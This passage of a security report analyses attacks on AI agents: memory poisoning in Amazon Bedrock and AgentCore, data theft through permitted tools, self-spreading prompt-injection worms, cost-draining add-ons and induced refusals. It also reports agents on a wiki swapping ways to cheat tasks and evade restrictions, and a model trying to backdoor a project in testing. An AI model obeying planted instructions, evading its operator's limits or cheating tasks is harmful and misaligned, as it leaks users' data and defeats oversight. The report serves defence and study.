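Google's reasoning also relies on a maintainer's judgement, which the forged approval was meant to mislead. A maintainer who read the code closely might still have caught the problem. Lisichkin acknowledges that Google's safeguards, including human review, kept these flaws from compromising the project.

Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own identity with narrow rights, instead of a user account that other workflows trust. Google gives developers similar advice in a guide to building secure agents with the kit. The workflow's check would have rejected adk-bot's comments if the bot had not been a collaborator.

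### A human attacker

A person planned this attack. One of Lisichkin's automated tools flagged the Gemini workflow as risky, but Lisichkin spotted the connection through adk-bot, wrote the planted text and revised it when it failed. The two agents carried out steps in the attack but did not choose its target or method, so neither was a machine actor.

The case suggests that an AI agent would need very little to attempt the same attack. Anyone on GitHub could see the workflows and adk-bot's role, and the attack required only a GitHub account and some persuasive writing. At Datadog, hackerbot-claw had already tailored its text to an agent's system prompt, although a person may have directed it.

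The forged review would take more patience, because the attacker has to win the project's trust first. AI agents can keep up such an effort for a long time. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the model spent 34 hours on the attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's test. AI has also taken a larger part in real intrusions since Lisichkin's work. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers are using groups of agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. But those agents work together for the attacker, and so far the evidence at Google that one agent can trick another into misusing its authority comes from a test that a person designed.

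## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, 2026: lasting control through an agent's memory

Companies use Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), to run AI agents they have built. In October 2026 the security firm Zenity Labs showed how a stranger who chatted with one public agent could reach the other agents in the same customer's account. The credentials the researchers took this way expire within hours, but the instructions they planted in the agents' memory had no such limit.

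### How agents in one account shared permissions

A company packages its agent for AgentCore as a container image, a file that holds the program and everything it needs to run. AWS runs each session in a separate small virtual machine. It keeps the agent's memory outside that machine, in a store that AWS manages.

An agent needs permission to reach its memory or anything else in the AWS account. AWS attaches permissions to roles. A program takes on a role while it runs and receives temporary credentials that prove it holds the role. A company can create a separate role for each agent, so that a customer service agent cannot read an accounting agent's notes.

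Many customers would not have had that separation, because AWS's starter toolkit, a program for setting up AgentCore agents quickly, did not create it. Unit 42 studied the toolkit and reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. The role that the toolkit created let any agent call the other agents, download their code, and read and change their memory. Because each agent held credentials for the rest, running the agents on separate machines gave little protection.

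To open a memory store, the attacking agent still needed the store's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 found the identifier in the target agent's container image, which the same role allowed the attacking agent to download.

### From one public agent to the others

According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for making web requests. They asked it in the chat to fetch its own temporary credentials from an internal address and send them to a server they controlled, and it did. The attack worked equally well when the agent used a command line instead of the web tool.

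The credentials also worked outside AWS's machines, so the researchers no longer needed to persuade a model of anything. They used the default role's permissions to list all the AgentCore agents in the same account and data-centre region. They then downloaded the agents' source code, read private conversations, called internal agents and collected keys to connected services.

They could also add and delete entries in the agents' memory. They planted instructions for an agent to fetch a certain web page before every answer and follow the instructions there. Brodt and colleagues would call this command and control, because the attacker can change the page at any time. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) describes planted instructions that forwarded users' later conversations to the attacker.

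This was a demonstration, and according to Spcnet.it, there is no known case of the attack being used on a live system. The attack required an agent that was open to strangers, could send requests over the network and ran under the default role. A customer who had written a narrow role would have lost control of only that agent.

### A flaw, or a default that customers should change

Zenity told AWS about the exposed credentials on 25 December 2025 and about the default role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS began requiring programs to request a session token before collecting their credentials, which makes the theft much harder for an agent that can only make simple web requests. In April AWS closed the report on the credentials as "informative". The default role was unchanged when Zenity checked on 22 June, but by 29 September AWS had removed its permissions to call other agents, read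 their private conversations and open the account's store of secrets.

AWS told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior". It had given a similar response to Unit 42, saying that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system". After Unit 42's report, AWS added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing.

AWS has a point, because nothing malfunctioned. The role granted exactly the permissions it listed, and customers could replace it. By contrast, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two vulnerabilities in AgentCore's developer software that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox. Spcnet.it notes that other flaws in the starter toolkit received CVE numbers, which identify publicly known software vulnerabilities, but it found none for Zenity's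 attack.

However, the default is a design decision, and people who use a quick set-up tool tend to keep it. A warning in the documentation helps only those who read it. AWS's later changes also suggest that the old permissions were broader than the service needed.

The dispute is about who should have prevented the attack, and has little bearing on whether an attacker who carried it out would have compromised the agents. A company that accepts a default role has not agreed to let the public read its finance agent's conversations. In the adk-bot case at Google, the software also permitted every step without the owner's agreement.

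### How a web page becomes a memory

An attacker can also plant a memory without any credentials. Unit 42 showed this on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a related service, with a travel assistant that could read websites and book, look up and cancel trips. The assistant stored a separate memory for each user. The researchers played both the attacker and the user.

When a conversation ends, the service has a model summarise it for the agent's memory. The model receives the whole conversation, including the text of any web page that the agent read. It also receives a standing prompt with instructions to include the user's goals and the agent's actions, and never to forget any detail.

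Unit 42 made a web page containing instructions hidden from human visitors. It formatted them to make the conversation seem to have ended and the instructions seem part of the summarising prompt. When the user asked the assistant to read the page, the assistant replied normally, because the hidden text was aimed at the summary.

The language model copied the instructions into the summary under an invented heading, such as "validation goal". The service then automatically saved every heading in the summary, so the model alone selected what to remember.

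At the start of each later session, the service inserts the saved summaries into the part of the prompt that holds the system instructions. When the user came back several days later to book another trip, the assistant made the booking as usual and also sent the booking details to the attacker. Text from a stranger's web page had reached the model as if it came from the operator, much as a rewritten system prompt would have at McKinsey.

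AgentCore's memory stores the events of a conversation and turns some of them into structured records, which agents retrieve later. If an agent retrieves only the records that seem relevant, a planted note may go unread for some time.

The damage also depends on who shares the memory. In Unit 42's experiment, the planted note affected one user. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, an earlier study of AgentCore, warns that developers can set up the memory so that all users share it, in which case a single planted note could affect everyone. AWS publishes guidelines for keeping users' memories separate but does not enforce them.

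Unit 42 ran its test with little protection and without Guardrails, Amazon's filter for harmful text. Amazon replied that Guardrails would handle such attacks effectively. In a separate test of applications with several Bedrock agents, Unit 42 confirmed that the filter stopped all of its attacks. The travel assistant test therefore shows how a planted memory works, but not how often one would get past a filter. A filter on incoming web pages would not have stopped Zenity's researchers, because they wrote directly to the memory store.

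Planted memories can also affect systems outside Amazon's services. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* reports that Zenity had earlier used an email to plant "malicious memories" in ChatGPT.

### Leaking data through permitted tools

The travel assistant leaked the booking through its tool for reading websites, which can also send information out. A web address can carry data, as when a search term appears in a browser's address bar, and whoever runs the website can read it. The planted note told the assistant to put the booking details into an address on the attacker's site and open that address.

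Zenity Labs' earlier study describes a leak that looks even more like office work. An employee of a fictional company adds a malicious tool to the gateway, the shared list from which the finance department's agents get their tools. The agents find the new tool while they are running, so nobody has to change their code. The tool's description includes an instruction to use it at the end of every interaction.

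The company's finance chief then asks an AI assistant for a summary of revenue and expected sales for the board. The assistant fetches the figures, analyses them and writes the summary. It then passes both the request and the answer to the new tool, called "compliance_tool", which sends them to the employee's private storage. The employee receives them even though only the finance chief's login can start the assistant.

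Both leaks would pass a check of whether the agent is allowed to use the tool. The travel assistant is supposed to open web pages, and many companies send copies of financial documents to a compliance system. The data leaves in small pieces, during working hours, while the agent is doing what the user asked, which makes the leaks much harder to notice than an intruder copying a database to an unfamiliar computer at three in the morning.

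Sending the itinerary to an unrelated website is unusual because booking a flight does not require it. To notice this, a monitoring system has to compare what the user wanted with what the agent sent and where it sent it, which is much harder than checking a list of permissions.

Lists still help if they are short enough. Unit 42 recommends limiting the websites an agent can open, and Zenity Labs recommends approving each tool by name. These limits make some agents less useful, since a travel assistant that can open only ten websites will miss many hotels. They also do little to protect the building firm's email assistant, which must be able to write to any new customer and so could write to an attacker.

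### When access ends and when control ends

Suppose the building firm runs its email assistant on a service like AgentCore. An attacker steals the assistant's temporary credentials and writes a false memory that the firm now sends a copy of every customer conversation to an outside archive, which in fact belongs to the attacker.

| Day | What happens | Can the attacker get in? | Does the note still work? |
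|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker writes the false memory | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The firm closes the hole and replaces the credentials | No | Yes |
| 10 | A customer discusses an extension, and the assistant sends the conversation to the "archive" | No | Yes |
| 14 | The office manager asks what the archive is, and somebody deletes the note | No | No |

The attacker lost access by day 2, or perhaps on day 1 if the credentials expired that evening, but kept control of the assistant until day 14. On day 10, the assistant followed the attacker's instruction and gave away a customer's conversation, although the attacker did not log in or send a message that day.

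The note is a form of persistence because the assistant continues to act on an outsider's instructions in each new conversation. The attacker's control is limited, since they can no longer ask for different data or call the assistant off, and one could argue that this is only the delayed effect of what they did on day 1. With a note like Zenity's, which makes the agent fetch fresh instructions from a web page, the attacker could still change the assistant's task on day 9. Blocking that page would stop the attacker from giving new orders, even if the note stayed in memory.

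The difference also matters to the firm's customers. A list of affected customers drawn up on day 2 would leave out the one whose conversation leaked on day 10. If the firm told its customers that the breach had lasted two days, it would be wrong.

Some false memories expire. On Bedrock Agents, a developer can choose how long the service keeps memories, up to 365 days. A one-week limit would have removed the note before day 10, unless the assistant had copied it into a newer summary. This could happen because the standard summarising prompt also includes earlier summaries. Unit 42 does not report testing this.

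### Planted notes and hidden programs

A planted note serves the same purpose as a hidden program on an ordinary server but responds differently to the usual remedies.

| | Hidden program on a server | Planted note in an agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the machine | The program survives if it is set to start automatically | The note survives, because the memory is stored elsewhere |
| Rebuilding the machine | Usually removes the program | Does not remove the note |
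| Changing the password | Does not remove the program | Does not remove the note |
| Changing the model | Makes no difference | The note survives, but the new model may not obey it |
| Scanning for malicious software | May find the program | Finds nothing, because the note is ordinary text |
| When it can act | At any time while the machine is on | Only when the agent runs |
| What to delete | The program, whatever starts it and any extra accounts | The note, the conversation record behind it and any copies |

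Changing the model has no real equivalent on an ordinary server. A newer model may be better at recognising a planted instruction, but memories are harder to distinguish from the operator's own rules when a service places them among the system instructions. If the firm had failed to find the planted instruction, it would be relying on the new model to ignore it.

The usual records may not reveal the note either. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) repeated Unit 42's AgentCore attack in a real AWS account to see what an investigator would find. Torkura is a co-founder of Mitigant, which sells such tests. The test created an attacking agent and a victim agent, carried out the attack in under a minute and then removed both agents.

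By default, AWS's activity log did not record the attacking agent reading or changing the victim's memory. Customers can turn on more detailed logging that records these actions, but it replaces the text of a new memory with a notice that AWS has hidden it for security reasons. An investigator could therefore prove that one agent had written to another's memory, but not what it had written. Genuine entries would also far outnumber the few from the attack.

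The investigator would have to read the memory itself. Anyone can read a planted note, while working out what a hidden program does can take an expert days. But the expert can recognise a malicious program without knowing much about the company, whereas recognising the note as false takes somebody who knows whether the building firm really has an outside archive.

An intruder with the old default role could also delete memory entries, and might remove the conversation record that a false memory came from. Bedrock can separately log every prompt that a model receives, and on Bedrock Agents the prompt includes the saved memories. If the customer had already switched on this logging, the false memory should still appear in the log for each session that used it.

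### Cleaning up an agent

Torkura recommends narrow permissions but warns that they stop "the access but not the persistence". The firm therefore has to repair the agent's memory as well as fix the security hole.

It should first pause the assistant or cut off its outgoing connections, because the next conversation may leak too. It should also save a copy of the memory before deleting anything, since that copy may be the only evidence of what the attacker wrote.

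The company then needs to remove every route the attacker could use to write the note again. In a later part of Zenity Labs' scenario, the employee has left the company and can no longer log in, but the malicious tool is still on the gateway. The former employee updates it to also plant instructions in the memory of an agent on the company's public website. If the company cleaned the memory but left the tool in place, the tool could plant the same instructions again.

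Deciding what to delete is harder. If the firm deletes only the note that the office manager noticed, it may leave behind the conversation record the service used to write the note, or a later summary that repeats it. Deleting everything written on day 1 would also miss later copies. The safest choice is to delete everything written since the attacker first got in, including entries from after day 2, and to restore an earlier copy of the memory if one exists.

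This would remove two weeks of the building firm's genuine notes, and the assistant might have to relearn details such as the tiler's name. If nobody knows when the attacker first got in, the firm should probably erase the whole memory. This is much less drastic than erasing a customer database, because most assistants can work without memories and gradually collect new ones.

A customer hit by Zenity's attack would have to do this for every agent the stolen role could reach. It would also have to replace any keys in the agents' code or in the account's store of secrets, since the attacker could have copied them. Tampering with the code is less of a worry, because the default role let an agent download container images, but Cornelißen's list of its permissions does not include changing them.

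Before using the assistant again, the firm can start a fresh session, read the full prompt that reaches the model and watch where the assistant sends data. To prevent a repeat, Torkura advises limiting who can write to the memory and checking where each piece of text came from before the service stores it permanently. That check could have flagged the archive instruction on day 1, because it came from neither the manager nor a customer.

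## Experiments with instructions that spread from agent to agent

The instructions that researchers planted through Amazon's services stayed in the agents they had reached. If a planted instruction also makes the agent copy it to places where other agents will read it, the attack becomes a kind of worm, which can spread without further work by the attacker.

A conventional computer worm is a program that breaks into a machine through a software flaw, installs a copy of itself and runs the copy, which looks for the next machine. A text worm is a written instruction rather than a program. An agent reads it, obeys it and copies it somewhere another agent will read it, such as an email, a shared file or a group chat. Owners can usually stop a conventional worm by fixing the flaw it uses, but a text worm is harder to block because it relies on the agent's ordinary ability to read and write.

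### Morris II

The idea goes back to *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), which described a text worm called Morris II, named after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. The researchers tested it in a laboratory on email assistants they had built, using real messages from the failed energy company Enron.

Each assistant stored incoming mail and retrieved the most relevant old messages whenever it drafted a new one. The attacker's email had three working parts: a jailbreak (j), an instruction to repeat the whole passage (r) and a harmful task (m), such as collecting private details from other emails. For the worm to spread, the model's output had to contain all three parts again, along with the result of the task (p):

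input: j + r + m → output: j + r + m + p

When an assistant retrieved the poisoned email while drafting a message to someone else, the model could write the passage and the private details into the draft. The recipient's assistant then stored that message and could repeat the process. The text around the passage could change each time.

The worm compromised about one new assistant for every five emails the model generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives further results from the revised study. Over 20 hops from one assistant to the next, copying and data theft succeeded almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

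The private details went to whoever received the next email, who was not necessarily the attacker. Some versions also needed a person to send the draft. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that checks for suspicious similarity between a model's input and output. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless messages. A worm that changes its wording at each step might be harder to catch.

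Brodt and colleagues describe a later demonstration, AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through the projects the assistants worked on. Two of the three worms in the researchers' collection reached five stages of the promptware kill chain, a higher share than the other types of attack achieved.

### Files that agents read again

Morris II stayed active only while the assistant kept retrieving the poisoned email. Many newer agents automatically read certain files, including their standing rules and task lists, at the start of each session or at set times. They reread any instruction in these files without having to search for it.

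In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Cline attacker had distributed. Their worm got an agent to add two things to its file of standing rules: a task to carry out each time it started, and a rule to send the worm's full text to other agents in shared channels. The worm reached agents through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace or a plain chat message.

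The experiment consisted of 2,250 trials with five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out the task after a restart and passed the text on. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. The add-on was the most effective route, at 82 per cent.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied three open-source agent platforms, which they left unnamed while the makers worked on fixes. They wrote a tool that searches a platform's source code for places where an agent can save text that the model will later read. The tool found 31 such places, 26 of which feed into the same part of the prompt as the user's requests. Zha and Wang observed that agents obeyed text planted in that part more often than text planted in the system prompt, but they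 have not published the rates.

The worm targeted the list of tasks that an agent checks at regular intervals. A message in a chat channel led the first agent to save the worm's instruction in its list. At the next scheduled check, the agent read the list and posted the instruction in the channel, where another agent picked it up. On each platform the worm infected a chain of three agents, and one further chain crossed from one platform to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. All the agents and accounts belonged to the researchers.

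Zha and Wang report that agents obeyed every time with both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they do not give the number of trials and both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026.

Agents often summarise what they read, which can weaken a text worm. In the chat version of AgentWorm, orders gradually turned into suggestions, and chains averaged 3.0 hops in tests capped at five hops. The add-on version averaged 4.8 because each agent received the same file. Zha and Wang used language models to find wording more likely to keep its meaning when summarised.

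### Stopping the cycle

Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing for an AI agent. A poisoned file does nothing until the agent reads it, and the text can then change what the agent does. This kind of attack requires both writing and reading, so their argument is about where to put the safeguard.

The proposed defence, RTW-A, marks a file as tainted if an agent writes to it after reading text from outside. It then stops the model from reading that file while the agent can still take risky actions, such as sending messages or running commands. RTW-A also locks the files that contain an agent's core rules and allows only short, structured entries into trusted memory. After an agent reads an email or web page, RTW-A either blocks its risky actions or requires approval for them.

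Zha and Wang prove that a worm cannot complete its cycle under these rules, provided that the software checks every relevant read and action and never loses track of which files are tainted. In tests on one platform, RTW-A stopped all of their attacks, and they say that normal work continued. They have not published measurements of how much RTW-A slows an agent.

The defence could be a nuisance for the building firm. Every customer's message to its email assistant is outside text and every reply is a risky action, so the office manager might have to approve each reply.

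OpenClaw already had a simpler defence, an optional sandbox that runs the agent's tools in a temporary, closed environment and discards any changes to the rules file when the session ends. The sandbox reduced AgentWorm's success rate to zero, but none of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse switched it on. Written warnings to the agent were much less effective. The most specific ones cut the success rate from 65 to 37 per cent across four of the models.

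### A worm that chooses its own exploits

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that spreads through ordinary software flaws and weak passwords, and uses a language model to choose how to attack each machine. Unlike worms that spread through planted instructions, it can infect machines that don't run an AI agent.

The researchers released the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm scanned the network, planned an attack on a machine, gained administrator control and installed a copy of itself. It used an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. Copies on machines with a suitable processor could run the model there, while the others sent their requests to those machines. An attacker would not have to pay for this computing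 power, and no AI company could cut off the worm's access to the model.

In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm took administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The copying continued for up to seven generations. Only 44 per cent of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. Most failures happened because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies could try again. The worm also attacked three machines with flaws published after the model's training had ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts by using public descriptions of those flaws.

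The conditions were very favourable to the worm. Every target had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block an attack. In the main runs, the copies also used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided. In a separate test, installing both the worm and its model on captured machines succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

This worm is a machine actor, since nobody directed it after its release. But in the experiment an AI attacked ordinary computers, so the results are little evidence of whether AI systems are easy to compromise. Fixing software flaws and separating parts of a network would slow this worm, but neither would stop a text worm that arrives through a channel the agent is supposed to read.

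### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a text worm grows depends on how many new agents each affected agent compromises. This is the number of agents that the affected agent reaches multiplied by the share that follow the worm's instructions.

If each agent reaches five others and 30 per cent obey, each case produces 5 × 0.30 = 1.5 new ones. One case leads to an average of 1.5 in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. If only 15 per cent obey, each case produces 0.75 new ones and the worm dies out after an average of four cases, including the first. With five contacts, the number of new cases grows on average only if more than 20 per cent obey.

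Zhang and colleagues make the same calculation with their measured success rates. They assume five contacts per round, which gives 2.0 new cases for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5. The number of contacts is a guess, and the success rates are an imperfect measure of obedience.

Those rates leave out agents that passed the text on without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55 per cent of trials, which would give 2.75 new cases with five contacts. But each trial allowed the worm up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. On the first attempt alone, the full attack succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 22 per cent of the time. That would give 1.1 new cases with five contacts and 0.88 with four, so a small change in the assumptions can determine whether the number of cases grows or shrinks.

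The Morris II figure of one new assistant per five emails is a rate per message. For the worm to grow rather than shrink, an affected assistant would have to send more than five contaminated emails to people with similar assistants before somebody removed the poisoned message.

Human approval reduces the number of new cases further. At AgentWorm's average success rate of 63 per cent, five contacts produce 3.15 new cases, so people would need to stop more than about 68 per cent of them to bring the number below one. Users might manage that if they read each message carefully, but not if they click "approve" out of habit.

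Averages can also mislead when agents differ. Suppose each compromised email assistant compromises 0.7 other email assistants and 0.4 coding agents, while each compromised coding agent compromises 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. The worm would die out within either group alone, but it spreads when the groups are connected because each compromised agent then compromises 1.1 others in total. Matsuoka gives a similar example with invented figures, in which the combined growth number is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside text and limiting what they can save reduces it to 0.381.

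Zhang and colleagues also modelled owners cleaning up infected agents. With five contacts and 5 per cent of infections removed per round, the share of agents infected settles at 95 per cent or more. If owners remove half the infections each round, it still settles at 37 to 58 per cent. The model treats 40,000 OpenClaw agents as equally connected, so these figures illustrate the risk of slow clean-up better than they predict actual infection rates.

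Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs did. Busy channels would make the attacker's text less prominent, people might notice one agent asking another to change its rules, and some owners would have stricter settings. They also tested each model separately, while a real channel may contain agents running several models, including newer ones that resist better. But a determined attacker could exceed the laboratory rate by improving the attack text, which followed fixed templates. When they adapted their worm to another platform, Hermes Agent, it got past a security scanner that had blocked the original version and succeeded 57 per cent of the time.

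### Control or repetition

Text can spread from agent to agent without controlling any of them. An email program that quotes the previous message in every reply will pass on an instruction without obeying it. The experiments therefore need evidence that each new agent did something for the attacker besides passing on the text.

| Experiment | What newly reached systems did | What outlasted the session |
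|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Copied the text and added private details to emails | The stored email, if a later search retrieved it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Changed their own rules, carried out tasks and tried to infect others | The changed rules |
| Zha and Wang | Changed their own task lists and posted the instruction; in one test, an agent sent out its system prompt and files | The changed task list |
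| Guan and colleagues | Ran a copy of the worm | No feature designed to survive removal, but other copies could break in again |

The AgentWorm trials provide the best evidence of lasting control over AI agents. The researchers judged success by checking for the changed rules and for files the task had created on the computer, rather than relying on the agent's account. In a further 90 trials, they restarted the agent five times, and the changed rules were still there every time. There is less evidence of spread through long chains of agents, because most trials followed the worm only until one agent passed it on. Zhang and colleagues tested longer spread in 90 separate chains.

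Some agents kept the text and passed it on even though their settings blocked the harmful task. Zhang and colleagues call them "asymptomatic carriers". Like an agent with a planted memory, a carrier is compromised even if its owner sees no damage. It also helps attack other agents, and it could carry out the harmful task if its owner later relaxes the settings.

Morris II gave the attacker weaker control. The assistant went well beyond repeating text by disclosing private details, but only when writing emails for which it had retrieved the poisoned message.

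Zha and Wang's tests show that spread and persistence can occur separately. An agent that could not write files passed the instruction on without keeping it, and an agent that could not send messages kept it without spreading it. In another test, an infected agent with few permissions got a more powerful agent to carry out the attacker's commands. The more powerful agent was a confused deputy, like the Gemini agent at Google.

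All of these experiments are demonstrations, because the researchers owned or controlled every system they attacked.

### Spread outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a text worm spreading between live AI agents. The most careful support is Matsuoka's review, which found text worms only in controlled tests but covers evidence only up to 5 August. A worm that did little except copy itself might also go unnoticed for some time.

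In a real incident in May 2026, a conventional worm used an AI agent's settings to persist. Matsuoka describes how the worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised about 323 packages on the npm software service and changed Claude Code's settings so that its malicious program ran again whenever a session started. Ordinary code copied the worm, so it did not need a model to follow any instructions.

In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had discovered prompt injections that spread between agents in simulated environments. Agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, and OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, also lists code comments as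 a carrier. OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such instructions.

In the closest live case, agents left messages for one another on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, reports that two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which it attributes to OpenAI's agents. The agents exchanged ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent directed the others to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

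These messages show that agents can influence one another through a live website, as they did through the message board before the attack on Hugging Face. But the account does not describe an outsider planting the messages or taking over anyone's agent, so this was coordination between agents rather than a worm.

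## Disabling an AI agent: what has been shown

Some attacks aim to stop an agent from working, unlike a text worm, which can spread only through agents that keep running. The owner of a disabled web server can usually tell, because the site no longer loads, but an AI agent can fail in less obvious ways. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) lists several of these as denial of service, including ending a task early, writing about only one topic and producing output in a format that other programs cannot read.

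### How much failure counts

It makes sense to call an agent disabled when it can no longer do the main work its owner uses it for, and stays that way until somebody repairs it or the work no longer matters. How soon the work stops mattering depends on the job. If the building firm's email assistant stops for ten minutes, the mail will still be there afterwards and the office manager may not notice. Ten minutes could be far too long for an agent sorting security alerts during an attack.

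The failure need not be total, but it must go well beyond the agent's normal error rate. If an assistant normally mishandles one email in twenty, an attack that raises this to one in fifteen has not disabled it. At nineteen in twenty, the firm no longer has a working assistant, even though the program is still running.

### Using up computing time or money

An attacker can stop an agent by overloading the computer it runs on. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed this with OpenClaw in *Taming OpenClaw*. They had the agent write a series of harmless-looking files, which together formed a program that used up the machine's processing capacity. When they told the agent to run it, processor use rose from almost nothing to the maximum, and OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the agent to its user, disconnected. Checking each command separately would not have revealed the attack. The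 researchers report a single case, without a success rate or recovery time.

An attacker can also waste the owner's money by making the agent produce useless text. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious add-on for OpenClaw that fetches information such as news headlines. Before releasing the information, the add-on makes the agent send it a long list of numbers several times, supposedly as a check required by the data provider. It rejects any shortened list. In the strongest version, the agent has to send the numbers from 1 to 2,000 five times.

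Most of the extra cost came from the model reprocessing the whole growing conversation at each step, so the bill rose even when the agent wrote a short script to produce the numbers. The researchers ran the attack in their own accounts and compared the typical cost of a request under attack with that of a normal one.

| Model | Normal request | Strongest attack | Increase | Expected answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
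| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times | No |

Only the Claude agent failed at its task, and it succeeded under the two weaker versions of the attack. The Gemini agent gave the right answer but took almost a minute longer in one recorded run. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a similar attack on six models. It reports that the models usually still completed their tasks and that filters and monitors rarely detected the attack.

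The added cost could stop such an agent if its owner has set a monthly spending limit. Until then, the agent still gives correct answers and is hard to call disabled. If every request went through the malicious add-on, a budget meant for 30 days would run out in about two at Gemini's rate of increase. With no limit, the agent would keep working, but the owner's monthly bill would be almost fifteen times as large.

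*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each step of a task a fixed allowance, with a shared reserve for retries that the agent cannot refill. In the paper's experiments, this limited the total cost while normal tasks still worked. Such a cap protects the owner's money, but an attacker may still stop the task by using up the allowance.

### Making an agent refuse

An attacker can also disable an agent by giving it a reason to stop, without interfering with its computer or budget. Steinberg and Gal tested this on a simulated household robot in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026). At each decision, a model received a picture of the room, its current task and a transcript of the sound from the robot's microphone. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up or stopping. The attacker could only add a short safety warning to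 the transcript, as if someone had shouted it or played it through a hidden speaker.

Across four models and seven system prompts, the phrase "robot must stop immediately" halted the robot in 33.9 per cent of trials, and the single word "stop" did so in 10.4 per cent. False hazard warnings generally worked less well, partly because the model could check them against the camera image. A warning about an approaching child succeeded in only 2 per cent of trials, but one about an overheating motor, which a camera cannot see, succeeded in 10.9 per cent. Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent evidence. In longer conversations, the success rate reached as high as 98.3 per cent.

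Telling the model to distrust what it heard reduced stops, but it also made the robot less likely to respond to real dangers. Some robots that no longer stopped kept acknowledging the warning or alerting people instead of doing the task, which Steinberg and Gal also count as disruption. But with some system prompts, one of the models did this in up to 59.8 per cent of trials without any attack, so the total disruption rate would overstate the attack's effect.

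The experiment shows that a stranger can interrupt a robot, but it is weaker evidence of disabling, because it mainly tested single decisions and not how long a robot would stay idle. A false warning also probably does not give the attacker access to anything, because the robot is supposed to stop when a stranger shouts.

Refusals last longer if the attacker can store a rule that causes them in the agent's memory. In another of their OpenClaw tests, Deng and colleagues used a prompt injection to add a false rule to refuse any request that mentioned the programming language C++. In a later session, the agent refused to write a simple C++ program. Such a rule would disable the agent for someone who works in C++, but most other people would never notice it.

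People have also used induced refusal against live systems. In March 2026, an AI agent running on Claude was writing Wikipedia articles, against the site's rules, under the name TomWikiAssist. Anthropic had published a string of characters that made Claude stop responding, so that developers could test how their software handled a refusal. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a human editor used the string against the agent, which fell silent.

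clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the agent's own blog, describes how the attack affected the agent. Each scheduled session ended without an error message as soon as the agent fetched its Wikipedia talk page. Taking Wikipedia off the agent's task list did not help, because the string was already in the stored record of earlier sessions. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the record and changed the software to remove the string before the model could read it. When another editor tried the string again, it had no effect.

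This case meets the threshold for disabling because the agent stopped completely and needed repair. The operator had not agreed to let strangers switch the agent off, but the editor did not read or take anything and was trying to enforce Wikipedia's rules. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* reports that Anthropic had removed the string's effect by May 2026.

Criminals have tried a similar trick on AI tools that look for malware. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes a description of spyware whose file begins with text about nuclear and biological weapons. The computer ignores this text when running the program, but a model asked to examine the file might refuse to continue. Hugging Face's investigators ran into refusals of this kind that nobody had planned. Schneier's post does not show that the spyware text stopped a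 scanner, and conventional scanning methods still work on the file.

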